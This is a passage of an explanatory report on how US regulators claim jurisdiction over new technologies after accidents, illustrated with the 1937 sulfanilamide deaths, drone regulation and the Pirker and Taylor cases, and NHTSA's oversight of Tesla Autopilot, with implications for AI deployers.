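# Retroactive jurisdiction after accidents and the incentives it creates for AI deployers

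## What is retroactive jurisdiction, and why do regulators wait for an accident?

Retroactive jurisdiction is a regulator's claim that its existing legal powers already covered a technology, made once the technology is in use and usually after an accident or scandal. US agencies have made such claims, or similar ones, over small drones, driver-assistance software, laboratory tests and cryptocurrency. The question of whether existing powers apply now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

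The pattern gives AI developers (firms that build models) and deployers (firms that put them to use in products, often the same firms) a choice. They can approach a regulator before anyone compels them to, or ship the product while nobody enforces rules on it and deal with the regulator later. Which option is better for a firm depends on how often regulators step in late, what prompts them to act, and whether courts uphold their jurisdiction.

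A *late claim* is one such assertion of authority. A *triggering incident* is the accident, scandal or discovered flaw that the regulator cites, or clearly responds to, when it makes the claim.

### Where an agency gets its power

In the United States, an agency can act only under powers that Congress gives it by statute, so it can't regulate something just because it looks dangerous. Hurwitz and Manne (2023) start from this point in *Regulating into Uncertainty* and ask why Congress, if it knows enough to write the statute, doesn't write the detailed rules too. In large part, this is because Congress usually doesn't know enough. It names a subject in broad words, such as "drug", "device" or "aircraft", and leaves an agency to work out the rest.

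Most late claims of jurisdiction rest on broad legal terms that outlast the products lawmakers had in mind. For example, Congress wrote the legal definition of a medical "device" in 1976, and *The Mobile Health Revolution?* (Cortez, 2014) points out that nobody then could have imagined today's devices.

An agency with statutory authority can act in several ways that differ a lot in legal force. A rule binds everyone it covers, while an order binds a particular firm. Guidance explains how the agency interprets the law and, at least formally, binds nobody. A recall removes or repairs products already on the market, but not every agency can compel one. In the mid-1980s, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees American medicines and medical devices, could only recommend that a manufacturer recall a device. An agency can also go to court to seize goods or seek a penalty,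 and many of these disputes are settled before any ruling.

An agency can also choose not to apply rules that it says it has the power to apply, which is called *enforcement discretion*. Firms tend to like this because they can sell without going through the full process, but it makes the agency's inaction hard to interpret later. After ten years, the agency can say that it had the power all along, and the firms can say that they built a business on the reasonable belief that it didn't.

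When a rule applies matters as much as its force. *Ex ante regulation* consists of duties that a firm must meet before it sells or uses a product, such as obtaining an approval or a licence. *Ex post liability* is payment or punishment that courts or agencies impose after harm. The maker of a product that needs no approval can still be sued or prosecuted. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws this lesson from the prosecution of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. The network had no developed system of governance, so oversight fell to the courts, which applied existing law.

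For some technologies, it may even be better to regulate after an accident. Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov (2019), in *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?*, would let courts go first where the type of harm is obvious and only its frequency is unknown, as with crashes of self-driving cars. In each lawsuit, the litigants gather facts for the judge at their own expense. Where nobody can list the possible harms, as with 3D printing, they would leave the choice to a legislature because it depends on how much uncertainty a society will accept.

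They also point out that courts are bad at producing forecasts, since litigation collects what people have already seen. Someone with emphysema who sues a tobacco company for £50,000 will not pay for a £100,000 study of how cigarette prices affect cancer deaths, however useful the study would be to everyone else.

### What "retroactive" can mean

The term "retroactive jurisdiction" covers several things that are easily confused. Suppose a firm has put ten thousand delivery robots on city pavements, and one of them knocks down a child. The road-safety agency then announces that the robots are "motor vehicles" under a decades-old statute, and have been since the first one left the factory. The agency is claiming that an old law already covered the robots, which is retroactive jurisdiction in the strict sense.

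The agency might then fine the firm for every robot it sold without meeting the standards for motor vehicles. The fines would punish past conduct, so the firm would have a much stronger complaint. It could appeal to *fair notice*, the principle that the state may not punish people under a reading of the law they could not reasonably have known.

Or the agency might order the firm to fit better sensors to the robots already on the street, without penalizing it for past conduct. The firm would then have a new duty for products it had already deployed. Complying may cost more than the fine would have, but the agency would not be accusing anyone of having broken the law.

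Agencies often make these moves together, but they don't have to. An agency can claim that it already had a power without penalizing anything done before the claim. It can also order the recall of an ordinary car, over which nobody has ever doubted its jurisdiction. A firm that complains of "rules changed after the fact" may mean any of these moves, and its legal position is different for each.

Unlike a regulator that claims retroactive jurisdiction, a legislature that passes a new law after a disaster in effect concedes that the old law fell short, and the new duties normally apply from a stated date. The standard American example is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938.

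### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Patients had safely taken sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, for some time as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the firm's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. No law required a toxicity test, and the company laboratory checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The firm sent out 633 shipments, and more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

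The FDA put nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists on the search. With help from state and local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The legal basis for the federal seizures was very thin. No law prohibited selling an untested and deadly drug, so the FDA could act only because the product was labeled an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it had none. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it. The agency's commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained of having to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

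This case shows how late claims of jurisdiction arise, though it was not one itself, since nobody disputed that the FDA had jurisdiction over drugs. After a disaster, an agency uses whatever provisions the old statute happens to contain.

A bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been stalled for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history. Public outcry then led Congress to rework the bill's drug provisions and pass it, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. The act required firms to prove a new drug safe before releasing it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, a medical history that puts the deaths at 105, describes the FDA's earlier drug work as policing, mainly the confiscation of adulterated products. After the act, the agency increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new drugs, a shift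 from ex post towards ex ante control.

Regulators do not always wait for accidents. At the FDA, Campbell was already pressing for a stronger law before the disaster, and the delay was in Congress. A disaster can finally get a law passed, but harm alone may not be enough. Campbell pointed to dinitrophenol, a drug that had been killing and blinding people for years without getting Congress to pass the bill.

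### Why agencies wait

The best-known account of the problem is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British historian of science. In 1980 he wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. The effects of a technology that is still taking shape show up only as people adopt it, and by the time they are clear, many people have an interest in keeping things as they are. Legal scholars add the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to AI, and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment.

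*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley, 2016) describes how the general predicament Collingridge identified arises in American agencies, using fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles as cases.

Wansley's argument starts with what an agency must know before it can issue a binding rule. The agency has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give a reasoned answer to every substantive one. For major rules it also has to show that the benefits justify the costs, and a central government office reviews the figures. Opponents can then sue, and a court may strike the rule down as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency's record does not support it. An agency can meet these requirements for a familiar hazard, but the evidence it needs about a new one may not exist yet. When Wansley wrote, regulators did not know whether fracking contaminated groundwater or whether e-cigarettes helped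 smokers quit. Firms can exploit this lack of evidence by flooding an agency with comments that it has to address but cannot answer.

So the agency postpones the rule and, instead of running experiments, waits for information to come in slowly as the industry grows. At first the firms may be start-ups with no lobbyists or trade association. A few years later they employ a lot of people, know the right officials and have learned to act together. Wansley calls this growth in political influence interest-group entrenchment.

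He adds a subtler kind that needs no lobbying, in which the public gets used to the product. He asks readers to imagine that mobile phones caused cancer (studies have found no evidence that they do). In 1990, when the United States had about 5.3 million wireless subscribers, a restriction would probably have been politically possible. Today it would be far harder, even if the phone companies didn't lobby against it.

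Wansley concedes that he cannot prove any of this in the abstract and relies on his examples. The first step, that procedure has "ossified" rulemaking, is also disputed. Many scholars accept it, but Wansley cites a study of the Interior Department's rules by Jason and Susan Yackee that found only weak evidence of a serious problem, and a rejoinder by Richard Pierce that found the study deficient.

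Taken alone, this argument also implies that the agency never catches up, so it doesn't explain why agencies claim jurisdiction after an accident. Two additions seem to close the gap. First, an accident supplies some of the missing facts and, for a while, weakens the industry's political support. Second, the hurdles Wansley describes apply to new rules. An agency can avoid many of them, at least at first, by declaring in a letter or a lawsuit that an old statute already covers the product. If Wansley is right about rulemaking, the procedures that make agencies careful also push them towards late claims.

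### Threats instead of rules

Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends this kind of informality. He argues that threats can work better than rules while an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, but are much harder to justify once it has settled down. By threats he means warning letters, official speeches, interpretations and private meetings that give notice of possible action over particular behaviour. Without them, he reasons, an agency facing a new industry has two poor options. It can make long-lasting law on bad facts and then spend years defending it in court, or it can ignore the field during what may be its critical period.

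One of Wu's examples comes from internet service. In a 2004 speech, Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told the industry to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' right to reach the applications of their choice. The FCC had no rule requiring this. It then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. In 2005 the company settled and made a "voluntary" payment of $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing or conceding that the FCC had authority over the matter.

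Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, finds this alarming. He calls Wu's two options a false dilemma, because an agency that lacks facts can gather them by opening an inquiry, holding workshops, or starting a rulemaking and dropping it later. He also objects that threats let officials exercise power without a predictable procedure, and he cites a case in which a larger company fought back. In 2008 the FCC found that Comcast, a cable operator, had violated the agency's internet policy. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out the decision, holding that the Communications Act gave the FCC no jurisdiction over Comcast's internet service.

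Brito's objection about fact-finding seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Wu, who worries about what firms do and what users get used to while an inquiry is under way.

*Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) examines what happens to agency threats over time by comparing the FCC and the FDA. The FCC turned its threats into binding rules later in 2010, but the FDA never did so for medical software.

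For the FDA, the accidents involved the Therac-25, the first radiation-therapy machine to run mainly on software. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave patients in the United States and Canada overdoses of up to 100 times the prescribed amount. The manufacturer had removed the hardware failsafes of earlier models and relied on software instead. The manual did not explain error messages such as "MALFUNCTION 54", and operators saw them so often that they stopped paying attention. The FDA had not meaningfully reviewed the machine before sale because it entered the American market as "substantially equivalent" to an older product.

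Cortez recounts that in 1986 the FDA's commissioner promised the "least regulation" consistent with public health and safety. The agency published a draft software policy in 1987 and updated it in 1989. The draft exempted software that advised on treatment if a competent person had time to check its output before it affected a patient. The FDA never finalised the draft and withdrew it in 2005 without replacing it, later explaining that medical software had become too varied for one overarching policy. Lawyers kept using the withdrawn draft to advise clients because they had nothing else. In 2011 the agency issued a binding rule for low-risk systems that only store, display or pass on data from medical devices. For phone apps, it issued more guidance rather than a binding rule.

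Cortez concludes from this that a threat meant as a stopgap can become the default, and that it usually takes a tragedy or some other massive failure to dislodge it. He thinks agencies should use threats only briefly, as a step toward binding law.

The FDA half of this comparison has held up better than the FCC half. A federal appeals court struck down most of the FCC's 2010 rules in 2014. The agency adopted new ones in 2015 and repealed them in 2018. In 2023 its chair proposed restoring them, as In Compliance Magazine's *Compliance News* reported. The FCC did so in 2024, but another federal appeals court set the restored rules aside in January 2025. An agency gains little by turning a threat into a rule if the statute does not authorize it.

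The FDA example is more complicated because the agency already had jurisdiction over the Therac-25, a medical device it had cleared for sale. The overdoses revealed a feature that the agency's review had passed over, and even then the FDA responded only with a draft.

### What would count against these accounts

Societies sometimes do control a technology in time, although a strict reading of the Collingridge dilemma implies that they never do. Collingridge did not believe the strict reading either, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that he favoured early measures that adapt to new evidence. The fullest set of counterexamples is in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on about forty years of environmental and safety regulation.

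Some new technologies cause familiar harms. When a new factory process emits pollutants that chemists already know, regulators can predict their effects without fully understanding the process. Even in these cases, controls often come late. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone started reducing their emissions.

Nuclear power is a harder test because nobody could calculate its worst failures with confidence. Regulators and operators built in many layers of safeguards anyway. This was easier because there were few plants, experts ran them, and the feared outcome was so dreadful that strict control met no serious opposition. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the only large-scale failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, has a projected death toll of zero.

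The clearest case of control before harm is recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material from different organisms. The first experiments, in the early 1970s, raised fears that a dangerous organism could escape. Although no disaster had occurred, the research stopped under a moratorium while experts assessed the risk, then resumed under tighter laboratory safety rules.

The article acknowledges that this evidence is open to argument. A few decades without catastrophe may reflect good control or good luck, and the risks of recombinant DNA were so poorly understood that it is hard to tell which. Laboratory research also has public funders who can halt it, whereas a consumer app often reaches its users without anyone's permission. The article lists AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology among technologies so loosely defined that regulators have trouble knowing the risks and targeting controls.

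Regulators can also act too early, or at least be accused of it. One respondent in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI governance, remarked that the EU's AI Act took years to draft and that many still saw it as rushed and too early. Another granted that regulation lags behind innovation but called this "an old argument and not universally true".

Even where an agency did act late, the cause may not be the shortage of facts that Wansley describes. In 1937 the FDA had too little legal power. With software after 1986, it seems to have preferred to regulate lightly, a policy choice it could have made differently with the same information. An agency that had the facts and the authority, faced no entrenched industry and still did nothing would be evidence against Wansley's account, but not against Cortez's.

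Any list of famous examples will also overstate how regularly accidents and claims of jurisdiction go together. Late claims of jurisdiction after disasters make news and fill law reviews. Sensible rules written before anyone got hurt leave much less to study, as do accidents after which no regulator acted.

### Three questions for each case

To tell whether a regulator really claimed jurisdiction late, we need to know when it first asserted authority, what incident triggered the claim, and whether the claim held. The same questions apply to drones, driver-assistance software, laboratory tests and crypto. Each is harder to answer than it sounds, as the Madison River case shows.

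Powell's speech announced the FCC's position the year before the 2005 settlement. If we start from the settlement, the agency appears to have discovered its authority only after a company misbehaved. A timeline should therefore date informal statements as well as formal ones. It also matters whether a firm could have read the informal statements as a claim of legal power or only as a wish.

An incident counts as the trigger for a regulator's claim of authority only if there is evidence that the regulator cited it or was visibly responding to it. Timing alone is not enough. Something is always going wrong somewhere with a widely used technology, so almost any claim of authority will come after some accident.

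Whether a claim "held" is the hardest of the three to judge. Madison River paid $15,000 in 2005, so the FCC's claim worked then, but five years later a court rejected the FCC's authority in the Comcast case. American courts generally review only "final" agency action, and a speech or a warning letter usually doesn't qualify. A weak claim can therefore stand for years because nobody is able to challenge it, or because settling is cheaper than a lawsuit.

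## How did aviation law come to cover small drones?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flight in the United States, claimed authority over commercial drones in 2007, when few people had seen one. It had no serious accident to cite, so drones are a weaker example of late claims than they first appear. The FAA did not publish general rules for small commercial drones until 2016, and in the meantime it had to defend its authority against a challenge from the pilot of a $130 foam aircraft.

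### Advice for hobbyists, a notice for businesses

For decades the FAA largely left people who flew model aircraft alone. In *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (1981), which is about a page long, it asked them to stay below 400 feet, keep away from populated areas, give way to full-sized aircraft and notify the airport when flying within three miles of one. Compliance was voluntary. The FAA cited the general hazard to aircraft and to people on the ground as its reason, but no specific accident.

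In February 2007, the FAA's policy notice *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007) counted about 50 companies, universities and government bodies working on some 155 designs. The FAA was concerned that some operators were using the 1981 advice as the basis for commercial flights. It declared that the advice covered only hobbyists and that everyone else needed specific authority to fly, which for a business meant an airworthiness certificate.

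But the FAA was issuing only experimental certificates, for purposes such as research and crew training, and holders could not fly for payment. It had granted five of them. The policy therefore amounted to a ban on commercial drone flights, although the FAA had never followed the procedure for making a binding rule.

Some of the pressure for the notice came from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots and had been urging the FAA to keep unregulated drones out of navigable airspace. AOPA warned its members of "a potential three-dimensional minefield" in *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007). In Wansley's account of late regulation, a new industry gains influence while the agency waits, but here an older industry already had influence and wanted the newcomers controlled.

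### The same flight, paid and unpaid

Under the 2007 policy, a hobbyist could photograph a barn from 300 feet without permission. An estate agent who took the same picture with the same aircraft to sell the barn needed a certificate that the FAA did not issue. This distinction is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a falling drone hits just as hard whether or not its pilot is paid, though businesses might fly more often or over busier places.

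Hobby flying was an *unregulated niche*, meaning a product category, legal classification or place in which no regulator currently enforces rules on the product. Some businesses tried to fit into it by treating the 1981 advice as permission to fly, and the FAA accepted that they might be honestly mistaken. Others dropped that claim, and in 2014 lawyers at Hogan Lovells wrote that the industry had lost patience with the delay and that numerous operators were flying "in open defiance of the FAA's ban". The agency had sent many cease-and-desist letters, which are agency threats of the kind Wu defends, but it had pursued only one operator as far as a penalty by the time the ban faced its first real test.

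### Huerta v. Pirker

That operator was Raphael Pirker, a Swiss maker of aerial films. On 17 October 2011 he flew a Ritewing Zephyr, a foam flying wing weighing under five pounds, around the University of Virginia. A communications firm was paying him for pictures of the campus and its medical center. The FAA alleged that he flew at heights from 10 to 1,500 feet, under a crane, through a tunnel containing moving vehicles, and within about 100 feet of an active heliport. It also alleged that he flew straight at a person on a pavement, who had to jump out of the way. The agency listed no injury or damage.

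In 2012 the FAA proposed a $10,000 penalty, and in June 2013 it ordered Pirker to pay. It charged him under an old regulation against flying an aircraft carelessly or recklessly enough to endanger other people's lives or property, rather than with breaching the 2007 policy. The case then depended on whether the Zephyr was an "aircraft", which federal law defines as any contrivance "invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in, the air".

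Pirker appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents and hears appeals against FAA penalties. On 6 March 2014, Patrick Geraghty, one of its administrative law judges, dismissed the case. His ruling, the NTSB's *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), relied on how the FAA had treated model aircraft. The FAA had never required them to have registration or airworthiness certificates. It had asked their owners to follow safety advice voluntarily, which made little sense if binding regulations already applied. Geraghty added that the FAA's definition, taken literally, would cover a paper aeroplane.

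Geraghty also found that the 2007 notice did not give the FAA an enforceable rule. As a statement of policy it bound nobody, and if the FAA had meant it as a binding rule, the agency had skipped the required procedure. The FAA denied relying on the notice. But it had alleged that Pirker was paid, and Geraghty observed that payment seemed to matter only under the notice. He pointed out that the FAA had never defined "business", so nobody could tell whether a single paid flight counted.

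For the next eight months, people disagreed about what the law was. *Drone Pilot Who Ruined the FAA's 2014 Has Settled His Case* (Phillips, 2015) described commercial drones as "completely legal and entirely unregulated" for a good part of 2014. The FAA, quoted in TheBlaze's *FAA Says It Will Appeal Court's Drone Decision* (2014), said its appeal suspended the ruling until the full board decided.

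In November 2014 the full board reversed Geraghty. Its opinion, also titled *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), relies on the plain words of the definition, under which an aircraft is any device used for flight, with or without a person on board. Congress's 1958 version even included contrivances "hereafter invented". The board reasoned that the FAA could choose not to prosecute people who flew models, but that this did not take their models outside the law.

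Pirker had found a 2001 memo in which an FAA manager advised that the regulations did not apply to model aircraft. The board gave it little weight because the manager was not responsible for enforcement and the memo did not appear to have reached the public. The board also considered whether Pirker had fair notice that the rule applied to him, and held that the 1981 advice should have alerted a reasonable reader to the FAA's interest in safety.

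The FAA won a narrow victory. The board decided that the ban on reckless flying covered drones and sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had been reckless. It did not uphold the 2007 ban on paid flights.

The hearing never took place. In January 2015 Pirker settled for $1,100 without admitting guilt, and the FAA dropped some of its accusations. Pirker's lawyer, Brendan Schulman, said one reason for settling was the time needed to finish the case (Nicas, 2015, *U.S. Federal Aviation Administration Settles With Videographer Over Drones*). Like Madison River's payment to the FCC, the settlement ended the dispute before any federal court had ruled on the agency's power.

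### Hobbyists, registration and Congress

Congress had changed the law in February 2012, after Pirker's flight. The FAA Modernization and Reform Act told the agency to write rules for small drones and let it clear low-risk flights in the meantime. Section 336 of the act also protected hobbyists. It barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" that met five conditions:

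- the owner flew it strictly for recreation;
- the owner followed the safety guidelines of a national hobby organisation;
- it weighed no more than 55 pounds;
- it gave way to crewed aircraft;
- the owner notified any airport within five miles.

The section was a *safe harbour*, a promise not to penalise conduct that meets stated conditions, though the FAA could still act against anyone who endangered other aircraft. In June 2014, while Pirker's case was on appeal, the agency published its reading of the section, *Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft*, under which a flyer who missed even one condition lost the protection.

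Drones then became a popular gift. The FAA estimated that hobbyists flew 200,000 small drones in 2014 and expected sales of 1.6 million in 2015, about half of them in the last three months of the year. In October 2015 the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, announced that owners would have to register them. It acknowledged that it had previously chosen, "as an exercise of discretion", not to require registration of model aircraft. The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) followed on 16 December and took effect five days later, shortly before Christmas. The agency used an exception to skip the usual comment period for a proposed rule. Registration cost $5, and owners who failed to register risked fines or up to three years in prison.

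This step comes closest to being a response to incidents. The FAA cited 238 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights in 2014 and a rate of reports that had more than doubled since February 2015. Four pilots had seen a drone near the approach to Newark airport in August. The Forest Service had counted 13 wildfires that year at which suspected drones interfered with firefighting aircraft, up from four the year before.

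But these reports were mostly of sightings and close calls, and by the FAA's figures the number of drones was growing faster than the number of reports. The agency seems to have been responding at least as much to the many inexperienced owners it expected as to anything that had already happened.

John Taylor, a hobbyist from the Washington area, sued without a lawyer and won. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote for the court that "statutory interpretation does not get much simpler", because Congress had forbidden any rule regarding model aircraft and this was such a rule.

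The FAA had argued that the law already required every aircraft to be registered and that the agency was merely ending its enforcement discretion. The court rejected this argument, a clear example of a late claim. The FAA had never read the registration law as covering model aircraft, and the new rule imposed fees, paperwork and criminal penalties on people who previously had no obligations to the agency.

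Taylor also challenged new flight restrictions around Washington, which the FAA had announced in a revised version of its 1981 advice. He lost that challenge because he filed it more than two months after the 60-day deadline, so the court did not decide whether the restrictions were lawful.

His victory on registration lasted less than seven months. In December 2017 Congress restored the rule through a clause in a defence act. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group quoted in Unmanned Aerial's *Hobbyist Drone Registration Officially Back*, thanked Congress for restoring a registry it called critical for safety and accountability. In 2018 Congress repealed section 336 and replaced it with a narrower exception for hobbyists.

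Taylor had meanwhile brought a second case, against the FAA's 2016 rules for small drones, and lost. He argued that before 2012 the agency had read the law as excluding recreational models. The FAA replied that it had always had the power to regulate them and had chosen not to use it. In *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Chief Judge Merrick Garland (2018) wrote that the court did not need to settle this, because Congress had given the agency all the authority it needed in the 2012 act. The NTSB had accepted the FAA's claim that the old law always covered model aircraft, and a court had rejected it as a basis for registration, but the claim otherwise went undecided.

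### What early applicants gained

Some firms tried *early engagement*, which means approaching a regulator or accepting its process before they had to. Section 333 of the 2012 act gave them a way to do this by letting the FAA approve particular operations before the general rules were ready. In September 2014 the agency granted the first exemptions under this section, which allowed six film and television companies to film with drones. By the time the general rules took effect in August 2016, it had granted more than 5,000.

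An exemption made paid flying lawful, but only if the pilot held a conventional pilot's certificate and the firm registered each drone through the paper system built for full-sized aircraft. The 2016 rules were easier to meet. They opened paid work to anyone with a new remote pilot certificate, which required a written test, as long as the drone weighed less than 55 pounds and flew within sight in daylight or twilight. The first applicants for exemptions got a head start of just under two years, and later ones got much less. The head start probably mattered most to firms whose clients would not hire an unlawful operator.

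The consequences of flying without permission varied widely. Most firms seem to have received a letter at worst. Pirker paid $1,100 after three years of litigation. In 2015 the FAA proposed a $1.9 million penalty against SkyPan International, an aerial photography company, for allegedly unauthorised flights. SkyPan settled in 2017 for $200,000.

Schulman has suggested that Pirker's defiance also helped the firms that asked permission. In AVweb's *Drone Pilot Settles With FAA Over Video Flight*, he credits the case with spurring regulators to open new ways to get approval. The timing fits, since the first exemptions came six months after Geraghty's ruling. But Schulman was speaking as Pirker's lawyer, and Congress had created the route to them two years before the ruling.

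Amazon asked the FAA in July 2014 for permission to test delivery drones outdoors near Seattle, and the agency approved one experimental model in March 2015. Within days, Paul Misener, an Amazon vice-president, told a Senate subcommittee that the approved drone was already obsolete and that the company was testing newer designs abroad. He said no other country had made Amazon wait more than a month or two.

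Misener was lobbying for faster approvals, so he had reason to stress the contrast. But Amazon did move some of its work abroad, including to Canada and Britain, and made its first delivery to a customer near Cambridge, England, in December 2016. British flights also needed official permission, but Amazon had chosen a regulator that answered sooner.

### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Routine drone delivery requires flights that the operator cannot see, which the 2016 rules do not allow without a waiver. In 2024, Congress ordered the FAA to write general rules for such flights. The agency published its proposal, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025, nearly 11 months late. It also missed the 7 December 2026 deadline for the final version (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). On 8 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews major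 regulations, where it had been since 10 July.

Much of the dispute is about right of way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) describes the proposed exceptions, including for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports. The pilots' association that pressed for controls in 2007 objects, and wants drones to be able to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026.

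Some firms engaged early and already fly drones beyond the operator's sight under waivers, but they still don't know how much of that permission will carry over to the new system. Their trade association, the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, wants the final rule to include a way for them to transition to it.

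## How did the US car-safety agency come to regulate driver-assistance software?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety agency, could already order recalls of defective vehicles when driver-assistance software arrived. In April 2016 it announced that this power covered software too. By then, drivers had been using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision, for about six months. The first widely known death in a car running Autopilot came five weeks after the announcement. NHTSA didn't get a general recall of Autopilot until December 2023.

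### Recalls instead of approval

In the European Union, a carmaker needs official approval before it can sell a new model. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards. NHTSA can only check what it knows how to test, as it acknowledged in a letter to Google about cars that passengers could not steer (NHTSA, 2016).

NHTSA normally writes a standard for a new technology only after the technology is proven, so no federal standard specified how Autopilot should keep drivers paying attention. According to AutoInc.'s *NHTSA Releases Federal Automated Vehicle Policy*, the agency can respond to new vehicle technology by interpreting its standards, amending them or granting exemptions. It can also act against a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even where no standard applies.

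In the 1970s, courts read "defect" broadly in the government's lawsuits against General Motors. In a 1975 case about truck wheels that could fail when owners overloaded their vehicles, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, including any owner abuse the maker could reasonably foresee. The court held in 1977, in a case about carburettors that caused engine fires, that NHTSA need not wait for serious injuries before acting on a known hazard. These rulings later mattered for Autopilot because a driver who stops watching the road is misusing the system in a foreseeable way.

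An investigation usually begins as a preliminary evaluation. If the staff find enough evidence to continue, they upgrade it to an engineering analysis, with more data and testing. NHTSA can order a recall at the end, but carmakers usually agree to one first. A software recall is often an update that the car downloads.

### Who counts as the driver

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels, and NHTSA uses its definitions. In NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), they run roughly as follows:

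| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drives, and stays fully engaged |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together, in some circumstances | Drives, and stays fully engaged |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain circumstances | Rides as a passenger in those circumstances |
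| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Rides as a passenger |

NHTSA regulates vehicles, while the states license drivers and decide who may use their roads. California, for example, requires a permit to test cars at Level 3 or above. At Level 2 the driver is a licensed person, so the firm doesn't need a permit.

The levels describe who is responsible, which may have little to do with how well the software drives. Tesla classifies both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more ambitious system that also handles city streets, as Level 2. FSD might complete a whole commute without help, but it would stay at Level 2 because Tesla requires the driver to supervise at all times. State permit rules don't cover Level 2, so a firm can avoid them by making the human responsible. NHTSA's recall power, however, applies at every level.

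### A bulletin before the crash

NHTSA (2016) proposed its bulletin on automated technologies on 1 April 2016 and asked for comments. The Center for Auto Safety (2016), a consumer group that supported the proposal, traced the agency's broad reading of its powers to an earlier chief counsel, Frank Berndt. The group filed its comment on 2 May, five days before the fatal crash.

The final version of 23 September (NHTSA, 2016) treats software as "motor vehicle equipment", whether a carmaker installs it at the factory, another firm sells it as an add-on, or it arrives later as an update. Some commenters had questioned whether software and certain devices fit that term, but NHTSA replied that the statute was unequivocal, since it covers any "system, part, or component" of a vehicle as well as improvements and accessories. This reading seems easier to defend than the FAA's on registering model aircraft,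 because nobody doubted that NHTSA regulated the cars themselves.

The bulletin also describes the defect that NHTSA would later find in Autopilot. Under the bulletin, a system that lets drivers give up control may pose an unreasonable risk if its design doesn't adequately allow for a distracted driver who suddenly has to take over. Tesla could hardly complain in 2023 that it lacked fair notice of this theory, although the bulletin was only guidance.

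That week, NHTSA's parent department also raised the possibility of approving automated vehicles before deployment, according to the law firm Dykema's *U.S. DOT/NHTSA Issues Federal Highly Automated Vehicle Policy* (2016). This much larger change would have moved American car safety towards ex ante regulation, but carmakers were still certifying their own vehicles in 2026.

### From no defect to two million recalls

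On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007* reports that the car's automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver did not brake either.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot on 28 June 2016 and closed it on 19 January 2017. The investigation covered 43,781 cars, according to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). The agency found no defect trend. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Closes Investigation into Tesla AutoPilot Crash* (2017) highlighted the agency's finding that crash rates fell by nearly 40 percent after Tesla introduced Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. But NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that "no safety-related defect exists", as Green Car Reports noted.

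The 40 percent figure was unreliable. Randy Whitfield, a statistical consultant, sued to get the data behind it and published his analysis in 2019. Most of the cars lacked complete mileage records for the periods before and after Autosteer was installed. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59 percent. NHTSA's figure was therefore not evidence that Autosteer was safe, though this group of cars is too small and unusual to prove that it was dangerous.

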